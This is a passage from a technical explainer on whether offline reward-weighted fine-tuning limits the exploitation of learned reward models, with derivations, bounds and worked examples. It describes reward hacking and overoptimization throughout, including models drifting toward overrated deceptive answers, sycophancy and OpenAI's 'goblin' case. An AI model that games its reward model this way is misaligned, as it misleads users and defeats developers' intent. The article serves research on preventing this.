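# Whether offline reward-weighted training limits exploitation of learned reward models

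## What is reward-weighted training, and what does it mean to exploit a reward model?

A language model is a neural network that, given a prompt x, assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. It answers by sampling from that distribution. Developers first train the network to predict a very large body of text, then fine-tune it to favour the kind of response people want. In the simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, they collect example responses and raise the probability that the model gives to each. Reward-weighted training is supervised fine-tuning in which a second network, the reward model, scores each example, and the score determines how much that example counts.

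The main alternative to reward-weighted training is online reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates new responses throughout training, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Reward models make mistakes, and people often argue that reward weighting limits the effect of those mistakes because it can only favour responses already collected, while online reinforcement learning keeps searching for new ones. Assessing this argument requires terms for the reward model's errors and for how far training moves the language model.

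### Reward models and their errors

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Reward models build on that ability. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the standard construction, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in full, developers take a language model, append a small layer that outputs a single number r̂(x,y), and fit the network so that differences in this number predict the annotators' choices:

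P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The reward model r̂ is trained to minimise −log σ(r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂)) over all pairs, where y₁ is the response the annotator chose. Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The loss depends only on score differences, so a score of 2.4 means nothing by itself.

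The learned reward, r̂, differs from the true reward, r, which is the quality developers want, because the loss falls whenever r̂ picks up any feature that predicts the annotators' choices, including features the annotators never cared about. If careful answers also tend to be long, for example, r̂ can lower the loss by rewarding length. The benchmark RM-Bench tests for this. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), its designers start from pairs of a better and a worse response, and a language model rewrites each response into plainer styles, so that every response exists in a short form, a detailed plain-text form and a detailed form with Markdown formatting. A reward model that relies on length or formatting does well when the better response is the more elaborate one, and badly when the worse response is.

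Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute reward hacking to the way a reward model reduces the many things people value in an answer, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, to one number. Different responses can then get the same score, so a flawed reward model can fail to distinguish a valid proof from a fabricated argument. They add that the scores are least reliable for kinds of response that were rare in the comparisons used to train the reward model.

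The gap between r and r̂ is hard to measure, since nobody can look up the true reward of a response, and asking people about hundreds of thousands of responses costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the score of one large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the true reward. Most later experiments copy this approach. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They could then compute both rewards for any response. The setup is somewhat less realistic than one with human labels, because the gold model is a neural network of the same family as the smaller models, and its labels contain none of the fatigue and disagreement of human annotators.

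An error in r̂ matters once training moves probability towards the responses it inflates. Exploitation means gaining learned reward from the reward model's errors instead of from better responses. Almost any training on r̂ involves some exploitation. Overoptimization is the worse regime in which learned reward still rises while true reward falls. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but poorly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimized model earns more learned reward even on fresh prompts, but learned reward was the wrong target.

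OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mild case of reward exploitation. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI traced the increase to a reward signal it had designed to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. Staff compared outputs for the same problems with and without creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the signal gave higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI wanted playfulness, but training also reinforced the creature metaphors that came with it. The Nerdy setting produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, and the habit also spread to conversations without that setting. OpenAI does not specify whether the reward signal was a pairwise reward model, so the case is a clearer example of the mechanism than of exploiting that kind of model.

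### The weighted loss

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimises −Σ log π(y|x), summed over the prompt–response pairs in a dataset. Reward weighting multiplies each term by a non-negative weight that grows with the learned reward:

L = −Σ w(x,y) log π(y|x), with w(x,y) = exp(r̂(x,y)/β)

The constant β is the temperature. When it is small, the weights rise steeply with reward, so a few top-scoring responses dominate the loss. As β increases, the weights become nearly equal and the method approaches ordinary fine-tuning.

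Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) applied this procedure in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*. They fine-tuned a model of 8 billion parameters on ordinary examples, trained a reward model on human comparisons, used it to score about 100,000 existing responses, and then fine-tuned again with the weighted loss. The language model generated no responses during that last step. They rescaled the scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and set β = 5. Most of the scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5, so most of the weights lay between about 0.61 and 1.65. This selection was mild, since a response near the top of that range counted less than three times as much as one near the bottom. With β = 1, the same scores would have given a ratio of nearly 150.

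Filtering is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. Hu and colleagues also tried this, keeping only responses that scored above 0, which was the average on their rescaled scores. Filtering and exponential weighting differ from reinforcement learning in that they never use negative weights. A bad response can have a weight of 0, but no term in the loss pushes its probability down, so it loses probability only when other responses gain some.

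With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any distribution, the weighted loss has a known optimum. Write μ(y|x) for the data distribution, the distribution from which the training responses came. Then the best possible model satisfies

π(y|x) ∝ μ(y|x) w(x,y)

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to": multiply each response's original probability by its weight, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses.

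| Response | μ | r̂ | π at β = 1 | π at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

Halving the temperature raises the probability that the model gives response C from about a third to two thirds. This is an improvement only if C's true reward r is also high, which the formula doesn't take into account because it contains only the learned reward r̂.

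Many real datasets contain only one response per prompt, so the weights cannot be used to emphasise better answers to a prompt over worse ones. They can only make some prompts count more than others, and the network can learn what makes answers good or bad only by generalising across prompts.

### How far training moves a model

The support of a distribution is the set of responses it gives non-zero probability. In the example, the support of μ is A, B and C. A fourth response D with μ = 0 would keep probability zero under the optimum however high its learned reward, and the argument for offline training starts from this fact. Proofs that relate supervised losses to reinforcement learning tend to need a similar condition. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), for instance, derives its bound by assuming that the trained model's support lies inside the reference model's.

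Support is a yes-or-no matter. The density ratio, π(y|x)/μ(y|x), is finer: it measures how many times more probable a response has become. For C it is 3.4 at β = 1 and 6.6 at β = 0.5. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) condenses all the density ratios into one number, the average of their logarithms over responses from the trained model:

KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x))

The KL divergence, measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the example, it is about 0.30 nats at β = 1 and 1.06 nats at β = 0.5. However small β becomes, the divergence here cannot exceed log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, its value when all the probability is on C.

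Researchers use KL divergence from the starting model as a rough measure of optimization strength, because it includes all changes in the model, even those unrelated to reward. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence, and they advise against using the measure to compare different training methods.

Best-of-n is a simple selection procedure that samples n responses to a prompt from a model, scores them with a learned reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Using it to answer users leaves the model's weights unchanged. If developers instead fine-tune the model on the selected responses, the procedure becomes a form of filtering that Lambert calls rejection sampling. He reports that successful implementations have sampled 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

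The density ratio of best-of-n has a neat form. Let u be the fraction of the model's own responses that score no higher than y. When each single response is improbable and ties are rare, a lemma in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the ratio as n·u^(n−1). Best-of-n can therefore make no response more than n times as probable as before. The KL divergence follows in two steps. The logarithm of the ratio is log n + (n−1) log u, and the average of log u over the survivors is −1/n, so

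KL = log n − (n−1)/n

This comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.93 nats for n = 1024. The divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so drawing 256 times as many responses adds only about 5.3 nats.

For years researchers quoted the formula for the divergence of best-of-n sampling as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. In their counterexample, the model has two equally likely responses. Selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The bound is nearly tight when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice in n draws. This should hold for most paragraph-length answers and fail for one-word answers.

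### Four ways of training on the same reward model

The most cautious form of reward-weighted training makes one pass over a fixed dataset. The reward model scores each collected response once, and the language model trains on each weighted example once. Hu and colleagues' framework is offline in this sense, and they report that it used around 9% of the computing resources of the online method they compared it with.

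Developers can also make repeated passes over the same dataset. This doesn't change the responses or their weights, so the ideal optimum stays the same. Extra passes fit the network more closely to the finite sample, including any odd responses that scored highly.

When developers repeat the resampling, the training data change each round. The current model generates several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and developers fine-tune on the weighted or selected responses. The updated model then generates the next batch. The selection rule can affect which prompts stay in the data. Lambert contrasts keeping the top response for every prompt with keeping the highest-scoring responses overall. In his example of five prompts with four responses each, the overall rule drops one prompt and takes two responses from another. Each round is supervised fine-tuning with non-negative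 weights, but its data distribution μ is the model that the previous round produced.

Online reinforcement learning alternates between generating a small batch of responses and making a small update to the model. The usual algorithm for language models has been proximal policy optimization (PPO). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a process in which each update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The reward model is trained on comparisons between responses from an earlier model, and it usually stays frozen as the language model moves away from that earlier model. Gao and colleagues used frozen reward models in their online experiments and found that true reward first rose and then fell.

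Many developers restrain the online method by subtracting a penalty, β times the KL divergence from a reference model, from the learned reward. Beirami and colleagues give the ideal solution to this penalised problem as the reference distribution multiplied by exp(r̂/β) and rescaled. This is the weighted-loss optimum with the reference model in place of μ. In theory, a reward-weighted fit to the reference model's own responses and a penalised online run at the same β therefore reach the same distribution and exploit the reward model's errors to the same degree. If offline training is safer in practice, the safety must come from the limits of a finite dataset, how the network generalises beyond it, or how strongly developers optimise the reward with each method, rather than from the form of the weights.

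## Why would a fixed dataset limit exploitation?

Developers of offline methods for language models have given several arguments that a fixed dataset limits exploitation, and they don't all mean the same thing by that claim.

*Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to stating outright that a fixed dataset limits exploitation. Its method, A-LoL, trains only on existing responses. For each prompt, a small network estimates the average reward the starting model would earn. A-LoL discards every response that scores below this estimate and gives the rest more weight the further they score above it. In the main experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter dialogue model, this rule discarded about a third of the responses. Baheti, Lu and colleagues also trained the model with PPO, and it drifted towards short, safe answers, about a third as long as the responses people had preferred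 in the test set. They concluded that PPO needs a good starting model and a well-calibrated reward model, "which is not a limitation of offline RL methods" (RL is reinforcement learning). As worded, this is too strong, because A-LoL takes its weights from the reward model, and a badly calibrated one gives it bad weights. A more defensible claim is that bad weights do less damage when they can only reweight a fixed set of responses.

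*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) introduces ILQL, a method that learns how much reward a model can still expect after each token (a word or a piece of a word). The standard way to learn these values is to compute each token's value from that of the best token that could follow it. If that can be any token in the vocabulary, the maximum tends to fall on one whose value the network overestimates, and the error spreads back to the tokens that lead to it. ILQL takes the maximum only over tokens with non-zero probability in the data, which Snell and colleagues call an "implicit dataset support constraint". The constraint is implicit because ILQL estimates the upper end of the values that occur in the data, without using a list of permitted tokens.

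Another argument is that developers can inspect the training data. *Reinforced Self-Training*, or ReST, has a model generate a large dataset and then trains it on that dataset several times. *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024), which summarises the method, gives two reasons why this should reduce reward hacking, the more common name for exploitation: the dataset stays fixed during training, and developers can examine and filter it first. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) rely only on inspection. RAFT fine-tunes on best-of-n selections in repeated rounds, and they write that this "helps to mitigate the problem of reward hacking by monitoring the selected samples". Inspection only helps if somebody reads the samples and recognises the fault. Restricting training to existing responses would work without inspection, and its guarantee can be stated exactly.

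### Limits on how common a response can become

The simplest limit is that a response with zero probability under μ still has zero probability at the optimum. But if an online run with no penalty ever samples that response, the next update makes it more probable.

Taken literally, though, this guarantee covers very little. Dong and colleagues point out that a KL penalty also discourages any response that is impossible under the initial model, so penalised online training has the same property. And when a language model wrote the training responses, the guarantee excludes hardly anything, because these models give some probability to almost every string of text. In practice, a model that Snell and colleagues had fine-tuned on their data still gave some probability to extremely unlikely tokens. ILQL's value estimates for those tokens could be badly wrong, so the researchers had to add a loss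 term that pushed the estimates down.

A more useful guarantee concerns responses that are rare in the data. Rescaling the weighted-loss optimum, μ(y|x)·w(x,y), so that its probabilities sum to one gives the density ratio directly:

π(y|x)/μ(y|x) = w(x,y)/w̄(x), where w̄(x) = Σ μ(y|x) w(x,y) is the average weight for the prompt

If no weight exceeds c times the average, training makes no response or group of responses more than c times as probable. Suppose the reward model gives high scores to answers with invented citations, and 0.1% of the collected answers contain one. With c = 10, at most 1% of the trained model's answers will contain one.

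The value of c depends on the selection rule. Keeping the top tenth of responses gives c = 10, because each kept response has weight 1 and the average weight is 0.1. Hu and colleagues' exponential weights were far gentler. If their rescaled scores followed a bell curve, the average weight at β = 5 was about 1.02, so a response with a score of 2.5 became about 1.6 times as common. At β = 1, it would have become about 7.4 times as common.

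The same cap applies to good responses. A kind of excellent answer that makes up 0.1% of the data also reaches at most 1%. Dong and colleagues treat this as the main weakness of fixed datasets. They cite theoretical results that a model trained offline can match the best possible model only if the data cover everything the best model would do, which they consider unrealistic because there are so many possible responses. RAFT generates new responses for this reason. The restriction that limits exploitation therefore also limits improvement, and loosening it through reward weighting would allow more of both.

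### Quantilizers and expected harm

Jessica Taylor proved a bound of this kind for the quantilizer, her alternative to a maximizer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) introduces her proposal with the example of a maximizer whose only task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates her results for an agent that learns from human demonstrations. A q-quantilizer ranks the demonstrated actions by the proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often each action occurs. This filtering makes no action more than 1/q times as probable as before.

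Suppose the true reward is the proxy plus a hidden part that is never positive, so the proxy can overrate an action but never underrate it. If the demonstrations lose k on average through the hidden part, the quantilizer loses at most k/q. For example, if invented citations lower the true reward of the collected answers by 0.02 points on average, keeping the top tenth can increase that loss to at most 0.2. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same cap has a better guarantee. A strategy that sometimes takes an action missing from the demonstrations has no guarantee, because nothing limits how bad that action's hidden reward might be, and this makes the support argument rigorous.

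The assumption that the proxy never underrates anything is strong. Suppose a reward model overrates the top-scoring tenth of the answers by 9 points each and underrates the rest by 1 point each. The errors cancel, so the average loss from the hidden part over the data is zero (k = 0), but a quantilizer that keeps the top tenth loses 9 points per answer. A reward model that scores showy wrong answers above plain correct ones has errors of this kind. Carey shows that if the hidden part can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee.

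Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with a deliberately wrong proxy. They earned more true reward than reinforcement learning on the proxy in all three. Keeping the top 1% of demonstrations did much better than plain imitation for a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task in which the guarantee held. Carey notes that the theory leaves out two sources of error, since the quantilizer has only a sample of the base distribution and the trained network only approximates its target. With so few tasks, the results support the cap as a protection against errors in the proxy, but they don't show that filtering reliably improves on imitation.

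### The log N limit

A dataset with N responses to a prompt has a second ceiling, which holds however extreme the weights are. An exact fit to those N responses gives them probabilities p₁, …, p_N that sum to one, whereas equal weights would give each 1/N. The KL divergence between the two is

KL = Σ pᵢ log(N pᵢ) = log N − H(p)

where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy is never negative, so reweighting cannot move the model more than log N nats from where plain fine-tuning on the same responses would leave it. With 4 responses per prompt the limit is 1.39 nats, and with 30 it is 3.40. With one response per prompt it is zero.

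The limit also holds, averaged over possible datasets, for the distance from μ itself. A response y appears N·μ(y) times on average among N draws from μ, so any rule that picks one of the draws returns y with probability at most N·μ(y). The density ratio is therefore at most N, and the KL divergence is at most log N. Best-of-n has a divergence of log n − (n−1)/n, which is within one nat of this bound when n = N.

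Online training has no fixed dataset size N, so it can eventually sample a response that would be missing from any dataset of reasonable size, and then reinforce it. A larger dataset also weakens the protection, but only slowly, because the ceiling grows with the logarithm of N.

### From rare responses to reward errors

A cap on the density ratio limits how often a known fault appears. Developers usually don't know the faults, and what they want to limit is the total error in the reward. Write e(x,y) = r̂(x,y) − r(x,y) for the reward model's error on a response, and E_π and E_μ for averages over responses from the trained model and from the data distribution. The average size of the error under the trained model equals an average over the data in which each response counts in proportion to its density ratio:

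E_π|e| = E_μ[(π/μ)·|e|]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, where the root-mean-square of a quantity is the square root of its average square. Applied here, it gives

E_π|e| ≤ √(E_μ[(π/μ)²]) · √(E_μ[e²])

The second factor on the right is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the data; call it ε. The first depends only on how far training has moved the model, and it contains the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

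χ²(π‖μ) = E_μ[(π/μ − 1)²]

This is the average squared distance of the density ratio from 1. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and a few very large ratios can make it enormous. Under μ the density ratio always averages exactly 1, so expanding the square gives E_μ[(π/μ)²] = 1 + χ². The bound becomes

E_π|e| ≤ √(1 + χ²(π‖μ)) · ε

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, 1 + χ² is 1.78 at β = 1 and 4.60 at β = 0.5. Training can therefore raise the average error to at most 1.3 times ε at β = 1 and 2.1 times ε at β = 0.5. If no density ratio exceeds c, then 1 + χ² cannot exceed c either, so the average error is at most 3.2 times ε when c = 10.

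This also gives a condition under which overoptimization cannot leave the model worse than it started. Only score differences matter, so developers can shift all the scores by a constant so that the errors on the data average zero. The same inequality, with π/μ − 1 in place of π/μ, then shows that the true reward rises by at least the gain in learned reward minus √χ²·ε. With c = 10 and ε = 0.5, the true reward must rise if the learned reward rises by more than 1.5.

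The χ² bound can be loose. Suppose the reward model is off by one point on 0.1% of responses and exact on the rest. Then ε is 0.032, and with c = 10 the bound allows an average error of 0.1 under the trained model, although the cap alone limits it to 0.01. The bound is tight when the errors are largest on the responses whose probability training has raised most. Reward weighting makes this more likely, since it favours high scores and some scores are high because they are wrong.

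### Why a KL penalty protects less

The KL penalty that usually restrains online training does not control the multiplier √(1 + χ²), because KL averages the logarithms of the density ratios, and even a huge ratio has a modest logarithm. If training raises a fault from one in a million responses to one in ten and scales the other responses down evenly, the KL divergence is 1.06 nats, the same as in the three-response example at β = 0.5. But 1 + χ² is about 10,000 instead of 4.6, so the reward error can grow by a factor of 100 instead of 2.1.

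*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) studies offline training in which annotators compare pairs of responses drawn from a reference model, and developers use only those comparisons to improve on it. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the best model under a KL penalty of strength β can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as probable as it is under the reference model. Adding a χ² penalty of the same strength limits this factor to around 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the two limits are about 22,000 and 11, up to constant factors.

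They give an example of a prompt with four possible answers. The reference model gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half of the time. Two rare answers have probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons, and the fourth has the rest. One rare answer is worth 1, and the other rare answer and the fourth are worth 0. Quite possibly neither rare answer appears in the comparisons, so the data can't be used to tell which one is good, and the fitted reward model may give the high score to the wrong one. If it does, then with n = 10 and β = 0.22 the KL-penalised optimum raises the probability of the worthless rare answer from 5% to 48%, and the average true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.24. A smaller β makes this worse, and a much larger one keeps the result close to the reference model. Huang and colleagues show that with the χ² penalty, the shortfall against always giving the safe answer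 shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

Exponential reward weighting has the same ideal solution as a KL penalty, so this criticism applies to it too, but training on a finite dataset can prevent the failure. In the example, a weighted fit to the compared responses alone would be safe because neither rare answer is among them. Neither could gain probability, and the safe answer would rise to about 93%. The failure returns if developers sample thousands of new responses from the reference model and score them with the same reward model, because the overrated answer would then be in the training data with ten times the weight of the safe one. The protection therefore depends on how rare the faults are relative to the size of the dataset.

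Huang and colleagues' own method, χPO, slightly modifies direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO fits a language model to annotators' comparisons without a separate reward model, by treating β·log(π/π_ref) as a response's score, where π_ref is the reference model. Doubling a response's score under DPO requires squaring its density ratio, π/π_ref. χPO uses β·(π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)) instead, so a large score needs only a proportionally large ratio. This is equivalent to penalising the χ² and KL divergences together.

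A proof shows that, with high probability, χPO's shortfall in true reward against any rival model π* is at most of the order of √((1 + χ²(π*‖π_ref))/n), when β suits that rival. Here n is the number of comparisons, and the constants depend on the range of the rewards and the number of models considered. So the number of comparisons needed depends on how well the data cover the model developers hope to match, and χPO can't end up much worse than the reference model. DPO has no comparable guarantee unless the data cover every model it might choose. But nobody can calculate the ideal β in advance, and a default choice gives a weaker bound. The proof also assumes that the language model can represent the ideal solution and that annotators' choices follow the true reward through the standard preference formula. It therefore covers errors from having too few comparisons, but not errors from annotators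 rewarding the wrong things.

In a small test, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a summarisation model of 1 billion parameters and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. At β = 0.05, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO 55.8% after one pass over the data, which is no real difference. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. At β = 0.005, DPO won 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while χPO stayed above 50%. Both methods used the same fixed data and generated no new responses during training, so a fixed dataset doesn't prevent collapse by itself. But DPO also pushes down the probability of rejected responses, which reward weighting never does, so its collapse is weak evidence against reward weighting.

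### What the argument assumes

The guarantees for reward weighting depend on the weights staying close to their average. Exponential weights have no built-in limit. At β = 1, a response that scores 10 points above a typical one gets about 22,000 times the weight. Developers can cap the weights or the scores, or raise β. In A-LoL, Baheti and colleagues clip a related factor, the density ratio between the trained and starting models, to a narrow band around 1. Without a cap, the only limit is the number of responses per prompt.

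They also depend on the reward model being accurate on μ. The ε in the bound is the reward model's average error over the distribution that the fine-tuning responses come from, and a reward model can fit its training comparisons closely while making larger errors on other responses. In Huang and colleagues' proof, ε is small because the training comparisons come from the reference model itself. Developers who score responses from another source need new human judgements on a fresh sample of those responses to measure ε. Even when ε is small, the reward model can make large errors on a few responses in the dataset, and weighting favours the responses it scores too high.

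The formulas describe an exact fit after one round of training. Training a real network changes shared parameters, which can make the network more likely to produce responses that nobody collected. A second round of sampling would apply the same cap to a distribution that the first round had already shifted.

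## What if the reward model is wrong about responses in the dataset?

A fixed dataset keeps training away from responses that nobody collected, but it protects much less when the reward model overrates some of the collected responses. Suppose that 60% of the collected answers to a prompt are sound, with a true reward of 1, 39% are poor, with a true reward of 0, and 1% look authoritative but mislead the user, with a true reward of −1. The reward model scores the sound and poor answers correctly but gives the deceptive ones 3.

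| | Data | β = 1 | β = 1/2 | β = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answers | 60% | 73% | 50% | 13% |
| Poor answers | 39% | 18% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Deceptive answers | 1% | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| Mean learned reward | 0.63 | 1.01 | 1.87 | 2.73 |
| Mean true reward | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.05 | −0.74 |
| KL divergence from the data (nats) | 0 | 0.21 | 1.55 | 3.65 |

Mild weighting helps because it replaces poor answers with sound ones faster than it adds deceptive ones. The mean true reward peaks at about 0.67 near β = 1.5. Below β ≈ 0.83, the trained model is worse than one fine-tuned on the same answers with equal weights. The learned reward r̂ keeps rising as β falls, so a developer who tracked only r̂ would miss the decline in true reward.

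The trained model in this example only produces answers that are in the data, and the reward model looks good by the usual measures. The reward model is exactly right about 99% of the answers, and its root-mean-square error over the data is 0.4. At β = 1/2, however, its average error over the trained model's answers is 1.82, just under the χ² bound of 1.84.

The damage also depends on the selection rule. With exponential weights, overrating an answer by 4 points multiplies its weight by about 55 at β = 1 and by about 3,000 at β = 1/2. A filter that keeps every answer with a learned reward of at least 1 gives a score of 3 the same weight as a score of 1. It removes all the poor answers, raises the deceptive share only from 1% to 1.6%, and gives a mean true reward of 0.97. Stricter filters do worse: keeping the top tenth of the answers lowers the mean true reward to 0.80, and keeping the top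 hundredth leaves only deceptive ones.

### Why the top-scored response tends to be overrated

Selecting responses by learned reward favours overrated ones even when the reward model has no general tendency to overrate. Suppose the reward model's errors are independent of the true reward and average zero, and both follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Among 16 randomly drawn responses, the one with the highest learned reward scores on average 2.5 points above a typical response, but only 1.25 of those points are true reward. The other 1.25 are error, because the top-scoring response usually has both a high true reward and a positive error.

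This is selection bias. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the item's value. In the bell-curve case, half of the apparent gain is real, so the bias doesn't cause a loss. A loss occurs only when the errors fall mainly on bad responses, as they do with the deceptive answers.

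Khalaf and colleagues study best-of-n as a way to answer users, and they call the selection strength at which overoptimization begins the hacking threshold. In the three-answer example, the threshold is n = 4, where best-of-n reaches a mean true reward of 0.90. The mean falls to 0.70 at n = 16 and to 0.05 at n = 64, because almost half of the batches of 64 contain a deceptive answer. These figures also apply to offline training that keeps only the top response for each prompt, with n as the number of collected responses, so collecting four responses per prompt would protect this model well but collecting 64 would not.

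Khalaf and colleagues present a proof that the average true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. The theorem covers best-of-n and exponential weighting, but it is too broad as worded because it allows any bounded true reward. If the example had a fourth kind of answer, one in a billion, with the highest learned reward and a true reward of 2, the average true reward under best-of-n would rise, fall, and rise again once n reached the billions. It is safe to expect at most one change of direction only if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the learned reward increases.

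Their remedy, HedgeTune, searches for the turning point using responses whose true and learned rewards are both known, so it can only find a turning point that shows up in those responses. If developers measured the true reward of 50 answers in the example, they would have a 61% chance of seeing no deceptive answer. Stronger selection would then always appear to be better.

### Heavy-tailed errors

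The discussion so far has assumed that the reward model's errors are limited in size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when a few errors can be enormous. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The paper distinguishes light-tailed distributions, such as the bell curve, from heavy-tailed ones, such as financial returns, in which the probability of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

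Kwa and colleagues' first theorem shows that when scores are heavy-tailed, a model can gain any amount of learned reward while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point in KL divergence. The proof takes the responses that score above some high value t and raises their total probability to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average score. The resulting KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which those responses' probability rose, and with a heavy tail it shrinks to zero as t grows. For example, if the probability of a score above x is 1/x³, raising the average by 10 points requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats using scores above 1,000, but only 0.0003 nats using scores above a million. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a model gains almost no true reward, a result they call catastrophic Goodhart.

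Offline training can't follow this exact route, because a dataset of 100,000 responses would almost certainly contain no score above 1,000. Heavy tails cause a different problem for exponential weights. The average of exp(r̂/β) is infinite at every temperature, so the formula for the ideal solution has no finite denominator, and in a finite dataset a single response gets nearly all the weight. In 100,000 scores with the tail just described, the highest would typically be around 46 and the next around 37, so at β = 1 the first response would get about 14,000 times the weight of the second. If the scores followed a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the ratio would be about 1.2. Capping the weights prevents one response from dominating, but the response with the largest error still gets the largest weight.

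Filtering avoids extreme weights but doesn't recover the lost improvement. Kwa and colleagues consider a learned reward equal to the true reward plus an independent error, and keep only responses that score above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true reward of the responses that pass returns to the dataset average as the threshold rises. In this case, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error on an ordinary response. If the error's tail is light enough and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward instead grows without limit.

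To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model closely followed a bell curve, but its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average and was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of divergence from the chat model, for a gain of about 0.02 points. This is decent evidence against heavy tails in these two models, but weaker evidence about other reward models. Light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely but don't guarantee them.

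Under this result, light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward should never cause overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization with learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, and that responses with large errors tend to have features that people dislike. The errors in the three-answer example are dependent in this way, and the average true reward falls below zero even though the errors are bounded.

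### How much selection a reward model can support

The quality of a reward model depends partly on how many comparisons developers trained it on, so the safe strength of selection should depend on that number too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured this relationship in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of the true reward. A chat model with 4 billion parameters wrote 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the large reward model chose the better response in each pair. The researchers then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They enlarged the dataset by adding whole prompts, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered all 1,000.

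For the test, the same chat model wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. Aouad and colleagues selected from these fixed pools by best-of-n and, separately, by giving each response a weight exp(r̂/β) and rescaling the weights to sum to one. The second method is reward weighting without the fitting step, since it computes exactly the distribution that a perfect fit to the pool would reach. Neither method trained a network, so no response from outside the pool could appear, and any exploitation had to come from the reward model's errors on responses inside it.

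They varied the selection strength for each reward model and recorded the peak, which is the largest gain in true reward over the average of the pool. The peak followed a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. For the smallest reward model under best-of-n, this formula fitted the ten dataset sizes with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for growth in proportion to √M and 0.571 for growth in proportion to M. Using exponential weights instead of best-of-n gave an R² of 0.991, and the larger reward models gave between 0.970 and 0.989.

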